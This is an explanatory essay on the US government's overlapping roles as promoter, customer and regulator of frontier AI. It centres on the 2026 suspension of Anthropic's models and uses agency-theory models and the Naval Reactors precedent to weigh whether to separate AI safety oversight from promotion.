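# Governments as promoters, customers and regulators of AI

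## The roles a government plays in AI, and where they collide

Governments help the frontier AI industry grow, buy its products and set limits on it, all at the same time. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the moment and the companies that build them. In June 2026 all three roles affected one American AI developer, Anthropic. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Commerce was an odd source for such an order, because its primary mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", as the news site Transformer notes in *Making CAISI the AI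 agency we need*. A week before the order, President Trump had said that the government might take ownership stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). The Pentagon had already dropped Anthropic as a supplier.

### Promoter, customer, regulator

A government acts as a promoter when it helps its AI industry grow or outcompete rivals, through subsidies, permits, export support and public advocacy. Promotion also includes trying to remove rules set by other authorities. An official at the National Economic Council, the White House's economic policy office, has pushed for preemption, a national law or policy that overrides state laws, as Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic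 discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Shareholding is a strong form of promotion. A government that has paid out a grant can be fairly indifferent to the company's fortunes afterwards, but a government that owns shares gains or loses wealth with the share price, so an agency that holds back a model costs its own treasury money. Shares also carry votes, and a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June 2026 would give the public voting rights and seats on AI companies' boards. A stake could therefore in principle serve oversight, but the government would still have a financial interest in the share price.

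As a customer, a government buys and uses AI, including for defense and intelligence. A big buyer can write conditions into a contract or refuse to buy without needing a new law. A government can also go further and shut a supplier out of defense contracts, as the Pentagon did earlier in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security.

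A government acts as a regulator when it sets, checks or enforces limits on AI. In the United States, the federal powers made for this purpose are limited. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on release review, the government's examination of a frontier model before the public can use it. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order forbids any mandatory licensing scheme, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. The order assigned work to bodies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). NIST houses the US testing center, the Commerce Department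 unit that tests frontier models. The center was called AISI from 2023, CAISI from June 2025 and CAISSI from autumn 2026.

A White House task force has overseen much of this since October. Trump calls it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, as Riley reported in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026). The table lists each body under its main role as of December 2026. Several bodies also have a second role, and the task force is listed under two because neither is clearly its main one.

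| Body | Main role | What it does | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Promoter and regulator | Coordinates the effort to keep the US lead; plans responses to AI-enabled threats | Riley |
| Commerce Department | Promoter | Has economic growth as its primary mission | Transformer |
| National Economic Council | Promoter | Pushes for preemption of state AI laws | Axios |
| Justice Department | Promoter | Backs xAI in court against Colorado's law | Pillsbury |
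| Pentagon | Customer | Buys AI for defense; excludes suppliers it distrusts | Rozenshtein |
| Director of National Intelligence | Customer | Oversees agencies that use AI for intelligence; heads the task force | Riley |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (in Commerce) | Regulator | Administers export controls | Rozenshtein |
| US testing center (in Commerce) | Regulator | Tests models, with no power to compel anyone | Transformer |
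| NSA and CISA | Regulator | Have parts in the voluntary release review | Greenberg Traurig |
| Treasury | Regulator | Has work under the June 2 order | Washington Examiner |
| Federal Trade Commission | Regulator | Polices consumer protection and competition; its chairman is a vice chair of the task force | Riley |
| New York and California | Regulator | Have passed laws on frontier models | Pillsbury |

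### Where the roles collide

A promoter wants models on the market early, and a regulator may want to hold them back. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the release-review order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from tech industry leaders and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI czar (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*). Thirty days may well be enough to test a model, but the two roles still collided, because the pressure for a shorter review came from people who want the industry to move fast.

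A government's roles as customer and regulator can conflict in two ways. A military that has built its work around a model has a reason to keep that model in service and play down its faults. A customer can also use the regulator's powers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force, vowed to use export controls, among other tools, against AI companies that fail to cooperate with the government, The Information reported in *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Cooperation could mean sharing test results with safety staff, or it could mean accepting the Pentagon's contract terms. A company that faces both demands from the same official will find it hard to treat a safety warning as being only about safety.

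The government's roles as promoter and customer conflict less often in public. A promoter wants domestic companies to sell widely and investors to stay confident. A military buyer wants priority access to the best models, on its own terms, and may prefer that foreigners not have them. After the June 12 order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that each passing day vindicated the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, meanwhile, pressed Commerce to work with the company on reopening access. Rozenshtein observes that a long ban on a leading American model could have shaken confidence in the whole US industry.

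People who worry about one government holding several of these roles mostly expect too little regulation, and some evidence supports them. In September 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, where Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By November, the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were complying.

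The June 12 order points the other way. Sacks described it as a last resort against a company that had refused to fix a grave flaw in its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributed the order to a narrow workaround that exposed minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Both accounts come from interested parties. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities, which could reflect either a grudge against Anthropic or a flaw found only in its safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found a factual basis for concern about the models but no precedent for a licensing rule that covered every foreign person in the world. Even if the order was fully justified, the government had trouble proving its good faith because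 another part of it was fighting Anthropic in court. Leniency toward a company that the president favored or partly owned would raise the same suspicion.

### Neighboring problems

A dual mandate is a legal or practical duty on one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate it. The task force has something close to one, although it would have to regulate through other bodies. Under its charter, it must "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society" (SI is super intelligence) while preventing overregulation, and Trump's announcement gave it the job of keeping America in the lead. Such a mandate can do harm even when staff are honest and no lobbyist has contacted them, because they must divide their time and budget between promotion, which produces visible results such as new data centers, and regulation, whose successes are accidents that never happen.

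Regulatory capture means that a regulator puts the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's because of the industry's influence. It can happen even to an agency whose only duty is safety, for example if the agency depends on companies for its data or its staff hope to work for them later. The task force's charter also warns against capture, but in the form of rules that "stifle innovation and competition". Large companies sometimes welcome strict rules that small rivals cannot afford to meet. Capture can therefore lead to either lax or strict regulation, so the strictness of the rules alone is a poor guide to whether it has happened.

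A personal conflict of interest belongs to an individual. In autumn 2026 Musk and Palmer Luckey took roles in a Pentagon study of future autonomous weapons whose recommendations could benefit their own companies, SpaceX and Anduril, as McQue and Bowman reported in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026). The usual remedies are disclosure, selling the shares, or stepping aside from the decision. None of these resolves a dual mandate, because an agency that replaced every conflicted official would still have two jobs. Moves from office to industry are a harder case. Dan Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after resigning as Army secretary, and Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, cites a professor who thought the job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. One such hire raises a question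 about one person, but if officials came to expect such jobs and made decisions with them in mind, the practice would lead toward capture.

Every government also has to weigh one public benefit against another. A drug regulator does this when it approves a risky cancer treatment because the patients would otherwise die, and it has no duty to make the drug company prosper. A sensible AI regulator would consider the harm done by delay in the same way. But officials often describe the AI industry's success as a public safety benefit in itself. After the September meeting, Clayton called American leadership in AI "the most important thing for national security", as Gulf News reported in *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*. If he is right, an agency that speeds up American developers is also protecting the public, and a dual mandate becomes hard to distinguish from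 an ordinary trade-off. If he is wrong or only partly right, his argument allows officials to present promoting the industry as a safety measure even when it doesn't make the public safer.

Turf disputes are a separate kind of conflict, because two officials can fight over who leads the response to a threat even if neither wants to promote AI. Axios reported that in June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

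### Agency, department, president

A single agency, department or chief executive can hold several of these roles. The mix shows slightly in the name of the US testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is clearer in the Commerce Department, which houses the testing center, the export control bureau and the growth mission, all under the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline, and within days he was leading talks alongside the G7 summit on expanding access to advanced models.

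Moving the center out of the Commerce Department would put it alongside different government roles in AI. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have considered placing it in the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's mission could conflict with the center's safety work. Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move to the Department of War (the Pentagon) would transfer the center from a promoter of AI to the government's most forceful customer.

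Any of these departments would still answer to the president. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings. Others think that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. The task force already combines the roles at the White House level. Its leaders include the intelligence director, the Pentagon's technology chief and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

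Separating the roles below the president can still matter. An agency that both promotes AI and regulates its safety can settle conflicts between the two quietly, perhaps through a single manager's decision. Two separate agencies have to argue, and a president who overrules one of them leaves evidence of it. But a separate agency can be just as exposed as a joined one if the president can fire its head or cut its budget at will. Insulating a safety body from that pressure requires rules that make it hard for political leaders or promotional officials to change its findings, staff or budget. If the body is moved outside the executive branch, the two roles meet in Congress instead, which votes on both subsidies and safety laws.

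### Four views

Some people would take safety oversight away from any agency that also promotes the industry. Others would keep oversight and promotion together, because they think officials close to the industry and to the president know more and are listened to. A third group would regulate mainly by putting safety conditions in government purchasing contracts. A fourth would give safety judgments to bodies outside the executive branch, such as independent verifiers, which are private organizations the government licenses to audit AI developers against set safety outcomes.

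Much of the disagreement among these camps is about facts rather than values. The first two disagree on whether a duty to promote AI biases an agency's safety findings, and on how much knowledge and influence an agency loses when it is separated from the promoters. Both questions may matter little compared with money and legal power. The US testing center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and companies can legally ignore it. The case for purchasing depends on whether a buyer's leverage affects the models the public uses, and on whether a military buyer would use that leverage to improve safety rather than to get better prices or access. It is unclear whether outside bodies can learn enough about frontier models without becoming dependent on the companies that build them.

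## The case for separating promotion from safety oversight

The case for taking safety oversight away from agencies that promote an industry rests mainly on how organizations divide their attention. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) argues that an agency with several goals will do too little about a goal that outsiders find hard to measure if it conflicts with one they can measure easily.

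The results of AI promotion are easier to measure than those of safety oversight. Congress can count new data centers but not prevented accidents, so a year without accidents could reflect either good oversight or luck. Safety testing can also delay launches, so a manager who does more of it may have fewer results to show at the next budget hearing.

In this theory, Congress cannot be sure what officials care about, so it judges them by the results it can see and rewards or punishes them through budgets, hearings and changes to their jurisdiction. Officials then focus on those results, even if they care about safety as much as Congress does. Biber thinks this distortion may be at least as widespread as capture, and it would occur even in an agency that no company had ever influenced.

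Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, whose duties include timber, recreation, water and wildlife. Timber is easy to count, and until 2000 the planning rules required numerical targets for it but set much vaguer standards for the agency's other goals. Managers also judged field staff partly by their timber quotas. In 1960 Congress required the Service to manage its forests for all these uses, but its chief soon reassured timber executives that high timber output remained a primary goal. The emphasis shifted substantially only in the later 1980s and 1990s.

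Other explanations also fit this history. Members of Congress from timber states pressed the Service to keep cutting, and part of its budget came from timber sales. More than 90% of its professional staff in the 1950s were foresters, trained to see timber as the purpose of a forest. Biber acknowledges all of this. In statistics covering many US agencies, regulators with several purposes also tend to perform worse, although splitting them does not always help.

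### A model of divided attention

Biber borrowed the core of the theory from economists who study private firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Such pay may make teachers work harder, but it can also draw them away from things the tests miss, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a worker spreads effort over several tasks and the employer sees only a noisy measure of each. A noisy measure makes pay depend on luck, and workers who dislike risk want compensation for that, so the employer attaches weaker rewards to tasks that are hard to measure. When the tasks do not affect one another, the best reward for a unit of effort on a task is

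B / (1 + rcσ²)

where B is the value of that unit to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how fast the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

Suppose the public values promotion and safety equally, at 4 per unit of effort, and let r and c both equal 1. If the noise is 1/3 for promotion and 3 for safety, the formula gives a reward of 3 for promotion and 1 for safety. Those would be sensible rewards for two separate agencies. But suppose Congress applies them to a single agency, which chooses promotional effort p and safety effort s to maximize

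3p + s − (p + s)²/2

The last term is the burden of effort, which depends only on the total. A little more effort on either task subtracts p + s per unit from the agency's payoff, so the burden of each added unit grows as the agency gets busier. The agency puts all its effort into promotion, which has the higher reward, and stops at p = 3, where the added burden of more promotion would equal its reward. At that point safety work would add 1 per unit and subtract 3, so the agency chooses s = 0. A separate safety agency would maximize s − s²/2 and choose s = 1, while the promotional agency would still choose p = 3.

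This result assumes that both tasks draw on the same limited attention and that officials respond only to rewards, whereas real testers may take pride in finding flaws. It also assumes that the split brings in new people. One agency that did 3 units of promotion and 1 of safety would bear a cost of 8, while two separate agencies would bear 4.5 and 0.5. A reform that only divided the existing staff would gain less.

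Congress could instead keep one agency and reward both tasks equally. If the reward for each task is 3, total effort is still 3 and the agency has no preference about how to divide it, so Congress can ask for 2 units of promotion and 1 of safety. But Congress can only reward safety work it can see. If it rewards the number of tests, the agency will run a lot of tests, some of them trivial. Congress could also equalize the rewards by cutting the one for promotion to 1, but then total effort falls to 1. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme version of this result, an employer who cannot measure an essential task at all may do best to pay a fixed wage, with no bonus even for the task it can measure. By this logic, a combined agency protects safety by putting less effort into promotion, which gives people who care mainly about growth their own reason to want a split.

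The case for splitting weakens if the two efforts help each other. Testers who work closely with a developer may, for instance, learn things that help their colleagues support the industry. We can represent this by subtracting kps from the cost of effort, where k measures how much each task eases the other. If k is below 2/3, the combined agency still does no safety work. At k = 1 it chooses p = 3 and s = 1, the same as two separate agencies without that help, and at k = 1.5 it does more of both (about 4.7 and 3.3). Safer AI may also be good for the industry in the long run, but that will not change what officials do unless it makes their work easier or improves the figures by which Congress judges them.

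In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer dividing many tasks between two identical workers should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest, and should tie the second worker's pay more closely to measured performance. In government, that would mean a promotional agency with ambitious numerical targets and a safety agency with a steady budget that does not depend on this year's results. Congress made roughly this division in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission.

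They warn that the model exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks, because some tasks, such as producing goods and maintaining their quality, cannot always be separated. Biber makes a similar point about public land, where it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining and recreation on the same land. Releasing an AI model presents a somewhat similar problem, since one decision determines both when the company can sell the model and when the public is exposed to it. The testing that informs the decision is easier to separate.

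### Finding bad news and believing good news

A promoter also has reason not to look for bad news. An agency that finds a serious flaw must either act on it or leave a record that it knew, and it can avoid both by not looking. The Forest Service was slow to develop information about goals other than timber, which Biber sees as a large part of why it changed so late. This bias is harder to catch than a lie because everything the agency publishes can be true. A report of no serious flaws means little if the agency tested for the wrong dangerous abilities or spent too few days trying to break the model's safeguards.

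A government that promotes AI will have trouble getting its safety tests believed, even if it tests honestly. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and an impartial tester clears 95% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones. A model it clears has only about a 1% chance of being flawed. If a tester eager to see launches clears every sound model and 80% of flawed ones, a model it clears still has about an 8% chance of being flawed, barely below the original 10%. The public usually cannot tell which kind of tester it has, so it will discount the results of both, and companies with sound models lose the benefit of a clean result.

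In June 2026 the administration stopped the US testing center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The center belongs to a department charged with promoting growth, and outsiders can't easily rule out a promotional motive, though the decision doesn't prove one. Moving the center out of the department would help only if people believed that the two were really separate.

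### Rival advocates

These arguments support an impartial safety agency, but *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes a case for partisan ones. Good decisions often need evidence on both sides, and the paper argues that a government may get more of it from two rivals than from one neutral investigator. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarizes the reasoning, conflicting findings cancel out, so an investigator whose reward depends on the final decision gains no more from finding strong evidence for both sides than from finding nothing.

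Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, models an earlier version of the argument. A government can favor side A, favor side B or keep the status quo. Searching for evidence on one side takes effort and succeeds with probability x. Evidence for only one side moves the decision that way, while evidence for both or neither leaves the status quo. Suppose x = 0.6 and an investigator is rewarded for moving the decision either way. One search gives a 60% chance of the reward. A second search takes more effort and lowers the chance to 48%, because it may turn up evidence that cancels the first finding. The investigator will therefore stop after one search. Rewarding the status quo doesn't fix this, since someone who does no work also delivers the status quo. Tirole shows that when x is above one half, no reward based only on the decision will get one person to search both sides.

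Two rival advocates can be motivated to search for evidence. Each wins a prize if she finds evidence and her rival does not, which happens 24% of the time, so a prize of about 4.2 covers the cost of searching. For AI, this argument supports keeping a promotional agency that makes the case for early release and having a separate safety agency look for reasons for caution. Like opposing lawyers in a trial, neither agency would have to be balanced.

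Under this arrangement, Tirole notes, each advocate will hide evidence that hurts her own side. If one side conceals a weakness in its case and the other finds nothing, the government may keep the status quo when an open search would have justified a change. The case for rival advocates also depends on the government being unable to reward evidence directly. If it can, one investigator does just as well as two. A tester who breaks a model's safeguards can often show others how to repeat it, so the government could reward that finding whatever it then decided. A sound judgment about whether a company's overall safety case holds up is harder to reward, so the argument for rival advocates is stronger there.

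Beniers and colleagues add that advocates often take turns. In many European budgets, spending ministries first ask for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Taking turns lets the government set the second advocate's reward in light of what the first has found, which makes a full search cheaper. But the decision takes longer or, if time is short, the search is less thorough. An AI release review in which the safety agency responded after the promoter made its case would face the same trade-off.

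### Influence from industry

Companies also try to shape what officials think. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, academia and civil society. Most of the experts were in the United States, and the researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees saw a list of ways industry might influence AI policy, could add others, and then said which mattered most.

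Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews. This means steering what policymakers worry about, for example by warning that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. In 13 interviews, experts brought up advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings. In ten, they mentioned influence over academics, who often depend on companies for funding and computing power, and in nine, companies' control over information about their own models. Most of the experts who discussed harmful outcomes feared weak rules or none at all. Only three said companies might use regulation to affect competition.

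The study gives limited support to the case for separation. Wei and colleagues list among the possible results of capture a dual mandate that leaves an agency achieving only one of its goals. But no interviewee thought that companies were trying to capture policy through the structure of agencies, and most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. The sample was small, the researchers chose it partly for convenience, and the number of interviews that mention a channel does not measure how well the channel works. The interviews also predate the events of 2026.

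The channels the experts named would mostly survive a split. A separate safety agency would still depend on companies for information about their models, and it would hear the same warnings about China. But it would no longer have a boss whose own success depends on the industry's growth. Wei and colleagues put more weight on giving government and civil society money and technical expertise, so that officials can check what companies tell them.

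### Separation in Congress

Members of Congress have discussed the idea, mostly in a mild form. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the testing center to another department, partly because of Commerce's mission to promote growth. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, told Transformer that growing awareness of cybersecurity risks and the chaotic response to Anthropic's Mythos model had also prompted these early discussions.

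Neither bill would move the center out of the Commerce Department. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would only take it out of NIST, the standards institute that houses it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of a similar move, including the option of a standalone agency within Commerce. Under the multitask model, such a move would help to the extent that the new unit had its own staff, budget and measures of success, but the commerce secretary would still be accountable for economic growth.

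### Conflict at the top

Separation may only move the conflict up to the president or the cabinet. Biber largely concedes this point, noting that if two agencies need a third to coordinate them, the coordinator faces the same conflicting goals. Tirole adds that rival ministries can discipline a public enterprise only if the prime minister usually lets them do their jobs. A leader who routinely takes over their decisions becomes the single decision-maker again.

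The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models supports this objection. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The testing center seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its findings appear to have had little effect. Moving the center to another department would probably not have changed that.

Defenders of separation have two replies. A president who hears from two agencies may at least decide on better evidence, since each has looked for the evidence on its own side. Congress can also give the safety agency powers that don't depend on the president's attention. Biber contrasts agencies that can only comment on another agency's plans with agencies that can block them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service is close to the second kind. Other agencies must consult it on whether their plans would push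 an endangered species to extinction, and private groups can sue to enforce the law. The drawback is a good deal of litigation. Without such powers, a testing center that left Commerce could do little more than comment.

### The cost of delay

A regulator responsible only for safety may also ignore what the public loses from delay. In one of Tirole's models, a finance ministry that cares only about the budget cancels projects worth finishing, because it gives no weight to consumers' benefits. A safety agency could hold back useful AI systems for the same reason. Some excess caution may be worth accepting, because a government can shorten a review that turns out to be too long but cannot recall a model that anyone can download. But delay also does permanent harm, for example to a patient whom a new system would have diagnosed in time.

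Tirole suggests widening the ministry's goals a little. He notes that the French finance ministry was responsible for keeping consumer prices low as well as for balancing the budget. US law similarly requires the Food and Drug Administration to keep unsafe drugs off the market and to review new ones promptly. A law could require an AI safety agency to weigh the drawbacks of delay, or set it a deadline.

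A deadline brings back part of the original problem, because speed is easier to measure than thoroughness. An agency that finishes every review within 30 days will look efficient even if its tests are poor. Congress could let the promotional agency alone argue for speed while the safety agency concentrates on risk, but then someone above both would have to weigh speed against risk, and more would depend on that person's judgment as the safety agency's job got narrower.

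## The case for keeping promotion and oversight together

Somebody has to decide how much delay a given cut in risk is worth. People who favor a combined agency want one official to make that decision and answer for both the delay and the risk. The reactor designer Jack Devanney argues this about nuclear power. He objects that a safety-only regulator ignores both the losses from delay and the harm done by the energy sources people use in the meantime. He recalls an Indonesian nuclear regulator who said that coal's problems didn't concern him because his job was to make nuclear power as safe as possible. Devanney would rather leave the tradeoff to a market with set compensation for harm. But if a bureaucracy must decide, he wants it to be responsible for providing the power too.

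A small example illustrates his point. Suppose one AI model in ten has a flaw that would do 200 units of harm after release. Each month of testing halves the remaining risk but delays release, which does the public 2 units of harm. Immediate release has an expected harm of 20 units. Three months of testing brings the total down to 8.5, and testing beyond that does more harm than it prevents. An agency that ignored the harm from delay would never stop testing. One that counted only a tenth of that harm would stop after six months, when the actual total would be about 12.3.

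A combined agency can err in the other direction. If it counted the harm from flaws at a tenth of its true size, it would release the model at once, and the public would bear the full harm of 20. Devanney is right that someone must count both the harm from flaws and the harm from delay, but a single agency may not count them fairly. Biber's work on divided attention suggests that it will give more weight to whichever is easier to measure, which here is the harm from delay.

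### Naval Reactors

The best evidence that one body can both promote and oversee a technology well comes from Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the reactors on American submarines and aircraft carriers. According to an official history by the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), Captain Hyman Rickover became head of a new nuclear power branch in the Navy's ship design bureau in 1948. By the next year he had arranged for the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled all American nuclear development, to work together on two types of submarine reactor. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea in 1955, less than seven years after the branch opened. Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years. When Congress broke up the commission in the 1970s, Naval Reactors moved to what became the Department of Energy and kept its combined duties.

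By law, those duties cover research, design, construction, operation and disposal, including safety and health. The office sets the standards, buys the main components through a dedicated contractor, trains the operators and enforces its own rules. But Rickover sometimes gave up safety features to make progress. His first prototype had so many interlocks (devices that automatically shut a reactor down) that it could not stay running, so he disabled some.

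As of December 2024, the program was running 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that no member of the public has ever received measurable radiation exposure from the program's operations. Two U.S. nuclear submarines have sunk, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968. Surveys of both wrecks, most recently in 1998, found no sign that the reactor fuel had leaked, although low levels of radioactive cobalt from the cooling systems had reached the sediment. The surveys measured radiation, so they do not establish whether a reactor contributed to either sinking.

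The office has also been strict with itself. In 1967 it limited workers to 5 rem of radiation a year, 27 years before the same federal limit took effect (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*). Total exposure in 2025 was about 2% of its 1966 peak, even though the Navy operated 17% more nuclear ships.

A clean record of this length is strong evidence. If accidents that measurably exposed the public to radiation happened once in every 2,500 reactor-years, the program would have had only about a 5% chance of completing 7,600 reactor-years without one. An AI agency would need a long time to build a record that strong. If it had cleared 30 models without a disaster, the same reasoning would rule out only disaster rates above roughly one in ten models.

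Most of these figures come from the Navy. Harbor surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency agreed with them, but the latest of those date from 2005. Some states still do their own monitoring, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, recently examined the program's cleanup work in *Environmental Liabilities* (2026). The program has kept the public safe from radiation, but it still has about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it for old facilities, according to its director's statement to the Senate (Houston, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026).

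### Rickover's advantages

Naval Reactors serves a single customer, the Navy, which has the most to lose if a reactor fails. Sailors live beside the reactor, a submarine needs its power to fight, and foreign ports could turn nuclear ships away after an accident. In the multitask model, safety work here also makes the main job easier, so a combined agency does plenty of both. AI companies, however, sell to millions of customers, and a dangerous model can hurt people who have never used it. The naval example fits AI best where a military runs a model for its own purposes and its personnel bear most of the risk.

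Long tenure would be easier to copy. The director's term is eight years, although one director left after less than three. An official who expects to serve that long has reason to worry about a shortcut that might cause trouble in year six. The US testing center has been less stable, with three names since 2023, but Congress could give the head of an AI agency the same eight-year term.

Technical control would be much harder to reproduce. Headquarters engineers approve nearly every detail of reactor design and procedure, and the office keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories. These representatives can order work to stop, and if one orders a training reactor shut down, it cannot restart without the director's agreement. The engineers also work with a familiar technology, since every American nuclear warship designed after the mid-1950s has used the same basic type of reactor.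 AI companies design their own models and change them constantly. Even if the testing center could require companies to have their models tested, nobody yet has a detailed specification for a safe frontier model that the center could enforce.

Rickover also insisted on personal responsibility, which he said "can only reside and inhere in a single individual". When two agencies share a decision, each can blame the other for the result. His successors still interview officer candidates themselves, and Admiral William Houston has interviewed hundreds. A president could name one person to answer for both AI growth and AI safety. But the person responsible for a failed reactor is easy to identify, whereas harm from an AI model may be spread over many users and come to light years later, when its cause is in dispute.

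Finally, Naval Reactors promotes nuclear propulsion, and Rickover spent years arguing for it in Washington, but the office has no sales target and does not have to find buyers or raise a share price. In the early 2000s, its laboratory contractors earned a fee fixed in advance and got no bonus for finishing early. This resembles the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The Commerce Department's primary mission, by contrast, is growth. Congress could give an AI agency two of Rickover's advantages, long tenure and a named official, fairly quickly, but the others depend on how the industry works.

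### Borrowing expertise

Defenders of a combined agency say that outside regulators know too little. People who design or pay for a technology see it early, learn where it tends to fail and can demand data that its makers would not give an outsider. For this reason, Naval Reactors wants its headquarters staff to be as expert as its contractors. An AI safety office separated from the officials who fund computing projects or negotiate with developers might learn of a new model only shortly before its release.

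A regulator can, however, get expert advice without sharing its authority. The Atomic Energy Commission gained an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1953, and Congress made it a statutory body in 1957. After the commission was abolished, the committee advised its successor in reactor safety, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee has up to 15 members, drawn from industry, universities, national laboratories and government, who advise the regulator but don't make its decisions. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, credits the committee's licensing reviews with many new safety requirements and design changes.

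AI developers and promotional agencies could lend staff to a safety agency on similar terms, to help design tests without voting on a model's release. Borrowed experts may still favor their regular employers, and many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies under review. Borrowed experts also cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees or a law or contract requires the developer to give access. A combined agency without legal powers would face the same obstacle.

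### Money and the president's ear

Politicians tend to fund and listen to offices they need. The Department of Energy (2025) put Naval Reactors' budget at $1.946 billion for 2025 and asked for $2.346 billion for 2026. Nearly all of that goes to reactor work and facilities, so the closer comparison with the testing center's $10 million is the part of the request for program direction, roughly the expense of running the office, which was about $62 million. In his Senate statement, Houston thanked Congress for its "historically strong support". A testing center the president saw as essential to winning in AI might get more money too, and he might act on a warning from it that he would ignore from a distant regulator.

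The same closeness makes it easier to silence a safety office. The testing center has already had to stop publishing its assessments, and an office working directly for the White House would be no more able to refuse. Naval Reactors has more protection. It answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and when Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan set out its powers in an executive order that later became law. An AI office that moved closer to the president without similar protection could lose its influence the first time it gave him bad news.

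### Speed and the rivalry with China

Rivalry with China makes the case more urgent, because a disagreement between two agencies can delay a developer while a foreign competitor moves ahead. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, offer the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a better model. The act let private companies develop nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission. De La Bruyère and Picarsic write that this framework has guided American nuclear development ever since, and has helped the country lead in civilian and military uses of the technology while keeping it safe.

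The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did open nuclear power to business under federal control. But in 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission to separate safety from promotion, and federal control continued. This history therefore supports one national set of AI rules better than it supports giving one agency both jobs, since Congress can preempt state laws and still make a separate agency responsible for safety.

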